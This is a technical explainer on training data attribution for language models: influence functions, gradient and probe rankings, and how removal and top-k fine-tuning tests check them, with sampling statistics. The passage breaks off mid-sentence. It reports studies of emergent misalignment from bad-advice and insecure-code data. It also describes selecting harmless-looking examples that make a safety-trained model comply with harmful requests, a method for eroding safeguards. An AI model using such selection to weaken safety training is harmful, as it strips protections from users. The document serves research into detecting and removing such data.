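# Testing behavior-rate attributions by removing or fine-tuning on top-ranked training documents

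## Behavior rates and rankings of training documents

Training data attribution is the study of how a machine learning model's behavior depends on the data it learned from. A large language model learns from documents, which are web pages, books and code in pretraining, the first and longest stage, and mostly example conversations in later stages. An attribution method gives each document a score meant to measure how much it contributes to something the model does, then ranks the documents by score. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea, which predates modern neural networks, to statistical work on linear regression, where a single outlier can pull the fitted line arbitrarily far from the rest of the data. The paper calls documents with a positive influence on a prediction proponents and those with a negative influence opponents.

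Much of this work concerns one prediction at a time. Developers of language models often worry instead about patterns of behavior that appear only over many responses, such as how frequently a model refuses requests or gives dangerous advice.

### The behavior rate

To measure a habit, researchers fix a set of P prompts, let the model write R responses to each, and have a judge mark every response 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. The behavior rate is the average mark:

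B(θ) = (1/PR) Σₚ Σᵣ J(xₚ, yₚᵣ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters (its weights), xₚ is a prompt, yₚᵣ is the r-th response the model samples for that prompt, and J is the judge's verdict. The judge is usually an "LLM judge", a second language model that applies a written rubric.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Lee, Rosser and colleagues (2026) tried to remove several habits from a model, including telling users that their feelings are valid. To measure how often the model does this, one could write 50 messages from upset users and sample ten replies to each. If the judge finds the phrase or a close equivalent in 150 of the 500 replies, the behavior rate is 30%.

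In practice, set-ups differ mainly in their prompts and in what the judge counts as the behavior. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) uses ten responses to each of 44 prompts, which range from "hey I feel bored" to a message from someone with pressure in the chest. A judge scores each response from 0 (totally misaligned with human values) to 9, and scores below 3 count as misaligned. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies abstention, which means declining to answer a question that nobody can answer reliably. Its main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, which is a behavior rate over a restricted set of prompts.

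Any such rate has sampling error. With 440 responses and a true rate of 45%, the standard error is up to about 2.4 percentage points, so a change of one or two points after an experiment is weak evidence of a real effect by itself. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

### The kinds of training involved

Most of the experiments concern the stages after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with responses for it to imitate. The loss on document i, ℓᵢ(θ), is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the response given the prompt, so training makes the response more probable. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each document contains a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one, with the model from before this stage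 as the reference.

Many experimenters save computation with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices called adapters. LoRA also reduces the computation needed for attribution. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library that can compute gradients for the adapter parameters alone, so each document's gradient has orders of magnitude fewer entries.

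Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they also behaved badly in many ways unrelated to programming. Paulo and colleagues use datasets that each hold 6,000 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, and models trained on them also give harmful answers on other topics. Emergent misalignment suits attribution experiments because the datasets are small and the behavior is rare before fine-tuning. The judge rated more than 95% of the original model's responses as aligned.

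### The influence score

The direct way to measure how much one document contributes to a behavior rate is to retrain the model without it, but this is impractical for thousands of documents. Influence functions replace the retraining with a derivative. They come from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into machine learning. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) derives them in the form that language-model researchers now use.

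Suppose training finds the parameters that minimize the average loss over N documents. Give document i a small extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σⱼ ℓⱼ(θ) + ε ℓᵢ(θ)

Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training. At ε = −1/N, the extra term cancels the document's share of the average, which removes the document from training. Let f(θ) be a smooth quantity that rises as the behavior becomes more common. The influence score sᵢ is the rate at which f changes with ε at ε = 0.

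At a minimum the gradient vanishes, so for every small ε

(1/N) Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε and setting ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Hence dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ). The chain rule then turns a change in the parameters into a change in f:

sᵢ = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ(θ) points in the direction that raises the loss on document i fastest, and the minus sign reverses it because training on the document lowers the loss. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the resistance of the other training points. A single document can move the parameters a long way in directions that hardly hurt the fit to the other documents. Multiplying by ∇f(θ)ᵀ gives how much the resulting shift raises or lowers f.

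Removing document i corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −sᵢ/N. Removal should therefore lower f if the score is positive and raise it if the score is negative. The first-order prediction for a set of documents is the sum of their individual predicted changes. Quirke and colleagues state this additivity as an assumption, and it can fail for large sets.

As a toy example, suppose the model is a single number θ, the loss on document i is ½(θ − aᵢ)², and the four training documents have aᵢ = 0, 0, 0 and 4. Training gives the mean, θ = 1, and H = 1. With f(θ) = θ, the fourth document's score is 4 − 1 = 3, so the formula predicts that deleting it lowers f by 3/4. Retraining on the other three gives θ = 0, a drop of 1. The predicted change has the right sign but is somewhat too small, because the score is a slope at ε = 0 and a deletion is a finite step. In this example, the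 gap shrinks as N grows.

Sign conventions vary between papers, which causes confusion. Koh and Liang define f as the loss on a test example, so a document with a positive score makes the prediction worse. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) flips the sign, so removing a document with a positive score is predicted to lower confidence. Luo and colleagues use the convention given here, in which f increases with the behavior.

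The derivation also assumes that training reaches a unique minimum. Language models violate this assumption because a large network has many equally good solutions, which can leave H without an inverse, and because developers stop training before it converges. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with a related matrix plus a small constant on its diagonal, which always has an inverse. The score then estimates only how the parameters would shift if a penalty kept both them and the model's outputs close to where training left them. Grosse and colleagues did not test how well this estimate matches the effect of full retraining, and they note that earlier work found that influence functions match it poorly in neural networks.

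### A measurement function in place of the rate

The formula needs the gradient of the measurement function f, a differentiable stand-in for the measured behavior rate. The measured rate has no useful gradient. It is a ratio of two counts, taken after the model has written its responses and the judge has marked them, and an infinitesimal change in the weights does not change those responses or their marks.

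A common choice is the mean log-likelihood of example responses. The researcher collects M prompts with responses that show the behavior, and asks how probable the model finds those responses:

f(θ) = (1/M) Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ) log p(yⱼ | xⱼ; θ)

where Tⱼ is the number of tokens (word pieces) in response j. Luo and colleagues build theirs from 300 abstention queries that appear neither in the training data nor in the evaluation. This function is simple and cheap, but it rewards anything that makes those particular sentences more probable, including their tone and vocabulary. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric*, point to the same mismatch in data selection: the documents that most reduce next-token loss need not be the ones that most improve, say, the share of generated programs that pass their tests.

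The alternative starts from responses that the model itself writes. For a given prompt x, the expected verdict is the sum of p(y | x; θ) J(x, y) over all possible responses y, and only the probabilities depend on θ. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of that sum is

∇E[J] = E[ J(x, y) ∇log p(y | x; θ) ]

This identity is the policy gradient of reinforcement learning. With it, one can estimate the gradient by sampling responses, weighting the gradient of each response's log-probability by the judge's score, and averaging. Paulo and colleagues use ten responses per prompt and first subtract the prompt's mean score from each response's score. Aligned and misaligned responses then have weights of opposite signs, so the effects of what they share, such as being in English or offering advice, largely cancel. In expectation, the subtraction only multiplies every prompt's gradient by 9/10, so it does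 not change the ranking.

Paulo and colleagues weight the gradients by the judge's full score, but their behavior rate counts only responses that score below 3, so even this version does not exactly match the rate. A document that lowered the scores of many responses from 8 to 5 would change f substantially without changing the rate.

### Four ways to rank documents

The main obstacle to computing influence scores for a language model is the size of H, which has one row and one column for every parameter. The EK-FAC approximation (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately. It approximates a layer's curvature by combining two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, then corrects the eigenvalues to better fit observed gradients. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact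 block of H would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about 17 million each. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters. They also computed the product of ∇f(θ)ᵀ and the inverse matrix only once, after which each document required one gradient and one dot product.

Gradient similarity ignores curvature and measures whether a training step on the document would move the parameters in a direction that raises f. A single step of gradient descent changes the parameters by −η ∇ℓᵢ(θ), where η is the step size, and so changes f by roughly −η ∇f(θ)ᵀ ∇ℓᵢ(θ). *LESS* (Xia et al., 2024) adds up such effects over the steps of a short training run. Paulo and colleagues use only the final model and take the cosine similarity of the gradients, so that a document cannot rank high merely because its gradient is large.

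A probe is a direction in the space of a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. The direction separates responses with the behavior from responses without it, and a document scores high if its activations lie far along it. For DPO data, Xiao and Aranguri, in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), take 150 harmful requests that a model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. They feed the refusal and the compliant response to each request through the earlier model and average the differences in activations to get the probe. For each DPO document, they subtract the activations of the rejected response from those of the accepted one, then rank the documents by the cosine between the resulting vector and the probe. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, connect this approach with influence functions by computing influence on a direction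 inside the model instead of on example responses. They show that simple probe scores are first-order approximations to the result.

An LLM judge can also rank training documents by reading them. Goodfire had a model score the toxicity of the accepted and rejected responses and ranked documents by the difference. Paulo and colleagues had a judge rate bad-advice examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence. This method doesn't require access to the weights of the model under study, so its scores describe a document's content and don't account for what that model would learn from it.

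### What a ranking predicts

A high position in any of these rankings is a prediction that removing the document and retraining will make the behavior rarer. Influence scores also estimate the size of the change. A probe or a judge gives only an order, and using that order to decide what to delete adds the causal claim. Luo and colleagues accordingly call the two ends of their influence ranking "supposedly helpful" and "supposedly harmful".

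Reading the top-ranked documents cannot show whether the forecast is right. A document may display the behavior without teaching the model to do anything it did not already do, and Quirke and colleagues note that wording and meaning alone usually fail to predict influence. The forecast is about how the behavior rate would change if the training documents were different, and Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) points out that checking this directly by repeated retraining would take far too much compute. Testing the ranking as a whole takes far less. Researchers can change the top-ranked documents, retrain from the same starting model and measure the behavior rate again. They can then check whether the rate moves in the predicted direction, and whether it moves further than it would after changing the same number of randomly chosen documents.

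## Removing the top-ranked documents and retraining

In a removal test, researchers delete the top-ranked documents and retrain the model. The behavior rate can then fall no matter which documents they deleted, because there is less data, training is shorter, and results vary between training runs. Most of the procedure is meant to rule out these explanations.

### The procedure

1. Fix the evaluation prompts, the number of responses per prompt, the sampling settings and the judge.
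2. Train the unmodified model on the full dataset and measure its behavior rate.
3. Score every training document, using prompts that the evaluation does not use, and rank the documents.
4. Choose several removal budgets, for example 2.5%, 10% and 20% of the documents.
5. At each budget, make one dataset without the top-ranked documents, one without the bottom-ranked documents, and a random control that lacks the same number of randomly chosen documents.
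6. Retrain on each dataset from the same starting checkpoint (the saved weights from before this stage of training), with the same settings and several random seeds.
7. Sample responses from each retrained model and have the judge mark them.
8. Compare each result with the unmodified runs and with the random control.

Retraining has to begin from the starting checkpoint because the finished model has already learned whatever the deleted documents taught it.

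Let B(D) be the behavior rate after training on the full dataset D, let S be the k top-ranked documents, and let R be k random ones. With D∖S meaning D without S, the selection advantage is

A = [B(D∖S) − B(D)] − [B(D∖R) − B(D)] = B(D∖S) − B(D∖R)

If the rate is 45% for the unmodified model, 44% after random removal and 40% after removal of the top-ranked documents, then A is −4 points. The unmodified rate cancels out of the formula, but it is still worth measuring because it shows whether removing k arbitrary documents changes the behavior. Other rankings, such as one based on the documents' content, can replace the random control.

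### What the design choices prevent

The judge's mistakes matter less here than in a one-off measurement. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's blind spots largely cancel when it rates a model before and after a change, as long as they stay the same. The sampling settings also need care. Kaplan took a model that can reason before it answers and fine-tuned it on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice answered no differently from one trained on only correct advice. With reasoning off, the same models shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A removal test run only with reasoning on could therefore miss a real effect.

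Scoring documents with different prompts from those used in the evaluation guards against a kind of overfitting. A ranking built from the evaluation prompts may favor documents that affect the answers to those prompts in particular, and the test would then overstate how well the ranking captures the behavior in general. Luo and colleagues use separate prompts. Paulo and colleagues score documents with responses to the evaluation prompts, then check how much this matters. Rankings built from 22 of the 44 prompts predicted misalignment about as well as rankings built from all of them, but this check is only partial because the evaluation still included those 22 prompts. They get better evidence by splitting the prompts into three categories: questions about the model's worldview, everyday advice, and safety. Rankings built from one category also worked on the other two, though they worked slightly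 better on the matching category.

Removing the bottom-ranked documents tests whether the ranking has the right direction. If it does, removing the top should lower the behavior's rate relative to the random control, and removing the bottom should raise it. Some documents have a large effect on training simply because they are long or unusual, and deleting them might lower the rate of almost any behavior acquired in fine-tuning. If the rate falls in both cases, the method has probably found documents of this kind.

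Testing a single deletion budget can mislead. If too few documents are removed, noise hides the effect. If too many are removed, the top-ranked set includes ordinary documents, and the random control also loses many influential ones. At a budget of 50%, a random set contains on average half of the top-ranked set. An effect that grows over several budgets is also harder to attribute to luck than one that appears at a single budget.

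The next problem is randomness in training. The order of the documents is usually random, as are the initial values of newly added parameters such as LoRA adapters, so two runs on identical data give different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ about a retrained model's output f into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

The first term is the attribution method's own error. The second is variation between runs, which no method can predict from the data. Fixing the training data order and the initial values makes the second term zero. Luo and colleagues fix the order in all their runs so that reshuffling cannot cause differences between them.

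Fixing the training order and initial values produces a result that describes one particular model, while a developer who plans to retrain usually wants to know what happens on average. Ilyas and Engstrom also point out that many standard training routines are not smooth, meaning that a slight change in one document's weight can change the outcome erratically. Part of a difference measured under one fixed order may be specific to that order. The sensible compromise is to use the same order and initial values for every dataset within a replicate, then repeat the whole comparison with different ones. Deleting a document moves all the later ones forward into different batches, but setting its loss weight to zero leaves every other document in its place.

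The ranking also varies with the random seed. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from different seeds of the same model had a rank correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, fine-tuned a model on 118 Wikipedia passages about animal welfare and 118 other passages, and computed influence scores under five training orders. In every run, the ten most influential documents for questions about animal welfare were all animal-welfare passages, but the specific passages varied. One passage was in the top ten in four of the five runs, and several others were in three. A validation test within each run gave a perfect rank correlation every time, so it did not reveal this instability. Averaging the scores over several runs before choosing which documents to delete is an easy precaution.

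Deletion also shortens training. Paulo and colleagues train on 5,900 documents in batches of 16, so one pass takes 369 steps. Without 20% of the documents, it takes 295. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, studied the removal of whole datasets and found that the usual procedure exaggerates the influence of large ones for this reason. They train every reduced model for the same number of steps. Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining documents to make up the lost steps, and the difference in effect between removing the top-ranked and bottom-ranked documents hardly changed. Repetition also gives the remaining documents more weight, by 25% on average after a 20% deletion. The random control already equalizes the number of steps, so the correction matters most for comparisons with the unmodified model. The random control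 doesn't equalize the amount of text, which can differ if the top-ranked documents are unusually long.

The last check is on general capability, because damage to the model can move a behavior's rate in either direction. An incoherent model gives less harmful advice, which could be mistaken for success. A model that declines everything scores perfectly on abstaining from unanswerable questions. After rewriting documents, Luo and colleagues looked for such side effects by measuring general abilities and precision (how often an abstention was appropriate). A removal test should include the same measurements, for the random control as well. If capability falls further after removing the top-ranked documents than after random removal, the selection advantage may partly reflect damage.

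### How many runs a five-point drop needs

Suppose the behavior rate, measured on 440 responses, falls from 45% to 40% after removal. Paulo and colleagues report a drop of about this size for one of their datasets. If the responses are independent, each measurement has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 440), the 2.4 points given earlier. The difference between two such measurements has a standard error √2 times as large, about 3.4 points, so the drop is only 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in seven.

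Paulo and colleagues train 12 models for each condition. Averaging over 12 runs divides the standard error by √12, to just under 1 point, so the same drop is about 5 standard errors. That would be overwhelming evidence if the 5,280 responses in each condition were independent, but they are not, for two reasons.

One is that the responses share prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as separate observations. With n prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the measured rate is

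(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where x is a prompt's true rate and σ² is the variance of a single response to that prompt. More responses shrink only the second term. Suppose the true rates of the 44 prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible when some ask about chest pain and others about dinner guests. The standard error of one run is then 4.9 points, twice the simple figure. In real evaluations where several questions concern the same passage, Miller found that allowing for such grouping could triple the standard error.

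The larger figure applies if the 44 prompts are treated as a sample from a wider population of prompts. For a claim about these 44 alone, the spread between them is not sampling error, and the standard error is 1.9 points. Researchers generally want to make the wider claim, and pairing by prompt makes it much easier to support. Because both models answer the same prompts, researchers can subtract one model's rate from the other's on each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 44 differences. This removes the variation in prompt difficulty that the two models share. If the effect of removal varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference between two single runs from 6.9 points to 3.1. Kaplan also writes six paraphrases of each question, but treats the question as the independent unit.

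The other reason is retraining noise. All 440 responses from one run come from the same weights, so if that run produced an unusually harmful model, every response reflects it. Suppose the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. Adding the sampling error gives a standard deviation of √(4² + 2.4²) ≈ 4.7 points per run, and the difference between two averages of 12 runs has a standard error of 1.9. The five-point drop is then 2.6 standard errors, half of what the simple calculation gave. Sampling ten times as many responses from each model would raise this to only about 3 standard errors, because most of the noise comes from differences between runs.

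The remedy is to treat each run as one observation, calculating its behavior rate and taking the standard error from the spread of rates across runs. Even then, 12 runs may provide fewer than 12 independent observations. Paulo and colleagues combine four initializations with three data orders, so groups of runs share an initialization or a data order. If data order caused nearly all the variation, there would be only about three independent observations. Matching runs by seed across conditions helps, for the same reason that pairing prompts does.

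Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior and can bias the estimate. A full removal test also involves many comparisons. Four rankings, three budgets and two ends of each ranking make 24, of which about one should pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compares several models using a single regression with a random effect for each question, combined with a correction for multiple comparisons. A removal test could use the same regression with an added random effect for each training run.

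### Why nobody tests one document at a time

The most direct check of an influence score would be to delete one document, retrain, and see whether the rate changes as predicted. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) explains why this usually fails. The paper treats a training run as one draw from a probability distribution over models. The dataset shapes the distribution, while the initial weights and batch order determine which model is drawn. Deleting one document from a large dataset shifts the distribution very slightly, so detecting the shift takes a great many training runs.

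For an effect of size δ to equal two standard errors, each condition needs about 8σ²/δ² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 4.7 points, a five-point effect needs about 7 runs per condition. If that effect comes from deleting 1,180 documents (20% of 5,900) and the documents' effects add up, the average document accounts for about 0.004 points. Detecting an effect that small would take about 10 million runs per condition. Even a document with a hundred times the average effect would need about a thousand.

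Other researchers had taken poor agreement with single-document retraining as evidence that influence functions do not work in neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They show that common attribution methods can approximate the distribution of retrained models well, even when they cannot predict the outcome of any single run. Noise may not fully explain the poor agreement, though. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) credits Bae and colleagues with the point that influence scores in practice estimate a penalized shift, which differs from the effect of leaving a document out.

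Deleting a large set of documents makes the effect big enough to detect despite the noise. But this tests the ranking as a whole and provides little evidence about any single document.

Because training outcomes vary randomly, it is worth publishing the behavior rate for every run as well as the mean. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. Removing documents could likewise leave the average behavior rate unchanged while making very high rates more common, which would matter to a developer who intends to release one model.

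### What a drop, or no drop, rules out

If removing the top-ranked documents lowers the rate by clearly more than random removal does, removing the bottom-ranked ones raises it, and capability does not fall, then luck, a smaller dataset and general damage are poor explanations. The ranking carries some causal information about this behavior, for this model and this training recipe. The result does not show that every deleted document mattered, since a few hundred may have caused the whole drop. It also does not show that the scores are the right size, or that a simpler ranking would have done worse.

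A null result should be reported with a confidence interval. If the selection advantage is −1 point with a standard error of 1.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.7 to +2.7 points. Reporting this as "no effect" would be wrong, because the result is consistent with a useful drop of more than four points. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed, along with two checks that also suit removal tests. The first is a null test, in which two samples from an unchanged model should show no difference. For a removal test, the two samples should come from separate training runs on the same data, so that the comparison includes retraining noise. The second is a known dose, a change large enough that the measurement ought to detect it. Here one could add documents that reliably cause the behavior to the training data, then remove all of them and retrain. If the measured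 rate hardly changes, the test is not sensitive enough to judge a ranking.

Even a precise null result doesn't rule out that the deleted documents teach the behavior, because the remaining documents may teach it too. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate two goals that people often confuse. Untraining removes the effect of training on particular examples. Unlearning, in their sense, removes a whole behavior, including what the model learned from examples not listed for removal. In their example, two circles and a star are deleted from a dataset of shapes. A retrained model still recognizes circles because many others remain, but it gets the star wrong because there are few other stars.

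A removal test untrains documents exactly, by retraining the model without them. If 2,000 documents in a dataset encourage a habit and the test removes the 500 top-ranked ones, the other 1,500 may be enough to sustain it. A rate that barely changes therefore means only that the 500 documents made little difference given the rest of the dataset. Removing more documents helps detect this redundancy, since the rate should eventually fall once too few similar documents are left. It may never fall if the starting checkpoint already had the habit.

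Luo and colleagues raise the related objection that a null result after deletion is ambiguous. The ranking may have picked the wrong documents, or it may have picked good targets for which deletion is a weak intervention, and the removal test alone cannot distinguish these cases.

### The cost, and unlearning as a substitute

Testing top, bottom and random removal at three budgets, with 12 runs per condition, takes 108 training runs, plus 12 on the unmodified data. This is manageable for LoRA fine-tuning on a few thousand documents but infeasible for pretraining a large model.

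One way to save compute is to start from the finished model and try to make it forget the documents. Isonuma and Titov proposed this in 2024 under the name UnTrac. UnTrac reverses the usual gradient step, so that each update raises the loss on a batch of documents:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + η ∇L(zₜ, θₜ₋₁)

where zₜ is a batch from the dataset under study, L is the loss and η is the step size. The change in the model's loss on a set of test examples then serves as the estimate of that dataset's influence. A variant called UnTrac-Inv reverses the roles. It unlearns the test examples once and checks which training datasets the model now predicts worse, so a single run covers all of them.

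To check the estimates, Isonuma and Titov pretrained a model with 125 million parameters on eight datasets, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. On toxic text, UnTrac's estimates had a correlation of 0.42 with the retraining results, compared with 0.21 for the best older method. On text with gender bias, the correlation was 0.74. On false answers to factual questions, it was 0.31, while an older gradient-based method reached 0.59. These figures are less reliable than they look. Eight datasets are too few for a significant correlation, so Isonuma and Titov averaged over subsets of the test examples. They had also chosen the method's settings using the toxicity results. The results depended heavily on the optimizer as well. With plain gradient steps instead of Adam, the correlation on toxic text fell to −0.15. Isonuma and Titov do not present the method as ready for practical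 use. It also measures changes in the loss on fixed texts, which indicate a behavior rate only indirectly.

In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) compared unlearning with full retraining as ways to identify which group of training images had contributed most to a generated picture. On a dataset with ten classes of object, unlearning picked the same top class as retraining for 72.7% of pictures, against 71.6% for the best gradient-based method and 66.2% for simple image similarity. With a different unlearning objective, agreement dropped to 61.9%. On a harder task with 16 artistic styles, unlearning agreed with retraining for 45.6% of pictures, against 33.8% for similarity.

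Unlearning was about 100 times faster on the ten classes, taking 2 hours instead of 208. It was only five times faster on the artistic styles, where the reference models were fine-tuned from an existing checkpoint. Most removal tests on language models likewise repeat only a fine-tuning stage.

The distinction that Triantafillou and colleagues draw also suggests that an unlearning method can overshoot, suppressing even the part of the behavior that the remaining documents would have taught. The deleted documents would then look more important than they would under retraining. Murata and colleagues check their method against retrained models for this kind of reason, and a language-model version would need the same check. Where fine-tuning takes an hour or two, the retraining needed for that check may already be most of a removal test.

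## Training on the top-ranked documents

In a top-k training test, researchers fine-tune the starting checkpoint on only the k top-ranked documents, or on those documents mixed into other data, and then measure the behavior rate. This requires less compute than the removal test, and with a few hundred documents, a run takes a small fraction of the time needed to retrain on the full dataset. The two tests support different causal claims, and a ranking can do well on one and badly on the other.

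### Needed and enough

A removal test measures B(D∖S) − B(D), the change in the behavior rate when the model trains without the top-ranked set S. If the rate falls, the model needed S to reach its original rate, given the rest of the dataset D. Training on S alone measures B(S) − B(∅), where B(∅) is the starting checkpoint's rate. If the rate rises, S is enough to produce the behavior, at least from that checkpoint.

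Suppose that 300 of 1,000 training documents show an assistant opening its replies with a compliment, and that any 100 of them are enough to make a model do so 60% of the time. An attribution method ranks 100 of the 300 highest. Training on those 100 alone gives a rate of 60%, so they are sufficient to produce the behavior. They are not necessary, because the rate is still 60% when they are deleted and the other 200 remain.

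Suppose 50 documents describe a fictional assistant called Pavo that always answers in rhyme, and another 50 state that the model's own name is Pavo. After training on everything, the model rhymes in 40% of its replies. If the 50 descriptions rank at the top, deleting them brings the rate down to zero. Training on them alone also gives zero, because they don't identify the model as Pavo, so the descriptions are necessary for the rhyming but not sufficient.

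The results for the bad-advice datasets that Paulo and colleagues study are much like those for the compliments. Deleting a random 20% of the documents barely changed the misalignment rate, and training on a random 5%, or 295 documents, produced roughly the same rate as training on the full dataset.

An influence score is a slope measured at the full dataset, so it predicts the effect of removing documents from that dataset. Using it to choose a small training set extrapolates from the full dataset to a nearly empty one. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar distinction for pretraining, arguing that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. For example, a model that already pays compliments learns little from another compliment, even if early ones influenced it strongly.

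### Small sets, slices and mixtures

The simplest version trains only on the top k documents. The control trains on k random documents from the same dataset, and the selection advantage is B(S) − B(R), which should now be positive. Without this control, the test is nearly useless on data like bad advice, where almost any set of a few hundred documents raises the rate far above the starting checkpoint's. When k is small, a single random set may be unusual, so the control should use several independent draws.

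The full dataset is a poor substitute for the random control. Kowal and colleagues built datasets in which half the examples were harmful and half harmless, and had a judge rate how "evil" the trained model's responses were, from 0 to 100. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on everything. For insecure code, the score was about 1 with the full dataset and roughly ten times that with the selected part. But the selected part probably also has a smaller share of harmless examples, which lower the score, so some of the increase may come from leaving those out.

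Another design cuts the whole ranking into equal slices, such as ten slices of 10%, and trains a separate model on each, so every model sees the same number of documents. This tests the order of the whole ranking, whereas comparing only the top and bottom could succeed even if the dataset held a few potent documents, a few that counteract the behavior, and a large middle in which every document is interchangeable. If the ranking is informative throughout, the behavior rate should fall from slice to slice, as it broadly did when Paulo and colleagues tried this on bad advice. However, slicing can separate documents that produce the behavior only in combination. If the descriptions of Pavo fall in one slice and the naming documents in another, no model will produce rhymes.

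In the add-back design, researchers add the top-ranked documents to a neutral dataset N, meaning one that leaves the behavior rate roughly where it was. The quantity of interest is

B(N ∪ S) − B(N ∪ R)

and a run on N alone checks that the data really is neutral. The extra data keeps the model coherent and makes the number of updates the same in every condition. It also comes closer to ordinary training, in which the suspect documents are a small share of the total. The design suits habits such as refusal that a great many documents teach.

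A large neutral dataset may dilute documents that would have been enough in a smaller one. Adding the documents in several different amounts makes this easier to detect. A dataset that is neutral by itself can also supply something the documents need to produce the behavior. If the model happens to learn from N that its name is Pavo, adding the descriptions will make it rhyme, and the descriptions will look sufficient even though they aren't sufficient alone.

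Instead of deleting the top-ranked documents, researchers can give them more weight or rewrite them. Luo and colleagues compare deletion, upweighting and rewriting on the same selected examples.

### What else changes when the training set is small

Training on only the top-ranked documents involves far fewer updates than a removal test does. In Paulo and colleagues' setup, the full data gives 369 updates, 5% of it gives 19, and 1% gives four. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, takes ten updates to reach its maximum, so on that schedule a run on 1% of the data would end during the warm-up. Training on the top 1% did little in the short run, but when they repeated the documents to keep the number of updates constant, it recovered most of the misalignment rate, while the bottom 1% barely raised it. The top 1% therefore did little in the short run mostly because there was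 too little training.

Training for 369 updates repeats each of those 59 documents about 100 times, which is enough for the model to memorize much of their wording. It may then learn their quirks along with whatever they have in common. Repeating the random control equally often removes only part of this problem, because the top-ranked documents may be easier to memorize. It is safer to run the test both with one pass over the documents and with a fixed number of updates. If the selection advantage appears only under heavy repetition, it is weak evidence of what the documents do in an ordinary training run, where the model sees each of them once or twice.

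Some documents also teach the model less overall. After training on the full dataset, Paulo and colleagues' models gave bad advice in the trained subject about 95% of the time, compared with slightly below 80% after training on the 20% of documents with the lowest influence. Low-ranked documents therefore cause less broad misalignment partly because the model learns the narrow task less well. Researchers can detect this by measuring performance on the narrow task alongside the behavior rate.

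The starting checkpoint limits which behaviors any set of documents can bring out. Kowal and colleagues found that training on insecure code caused no misalignment in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, although it had some effect on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. A claim that documents are enough to produce a behavior therefore applies only to a particular checkpoint. Conversely, if a checkpoint is already close to showing the behavior, a little training on almost any data may trigger it, and the top-ranked documents will be credited with something the model learned much earlier. The random control catches this error if training on random documents has the same effect.

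### Selecting from ordinary chat data

In an early top-k training test, He, Xia and Henderson (2024, *What is in Your Safe Data?*) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 100 harmless-looking examples chosen by their gradients. The model then complied with harmful requests several times as often as it did after training on 100 random examples. The effect depended on the training settings, and in one test on math problems it was much weaker with larger batches. The same idea now works on a full post-training dataset. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026, *Follow the Gradient*) used a gradient ranking to remove 20% of about 940,000 examples.

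Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, selected chat samples with a probe instead of gradients. The probe, called a persona vector and written v, corresponds to a trait such as evil or sycophancy. The score for a sample, which Kowal and colleagues also use as one of their attribution methods, is the projection difference

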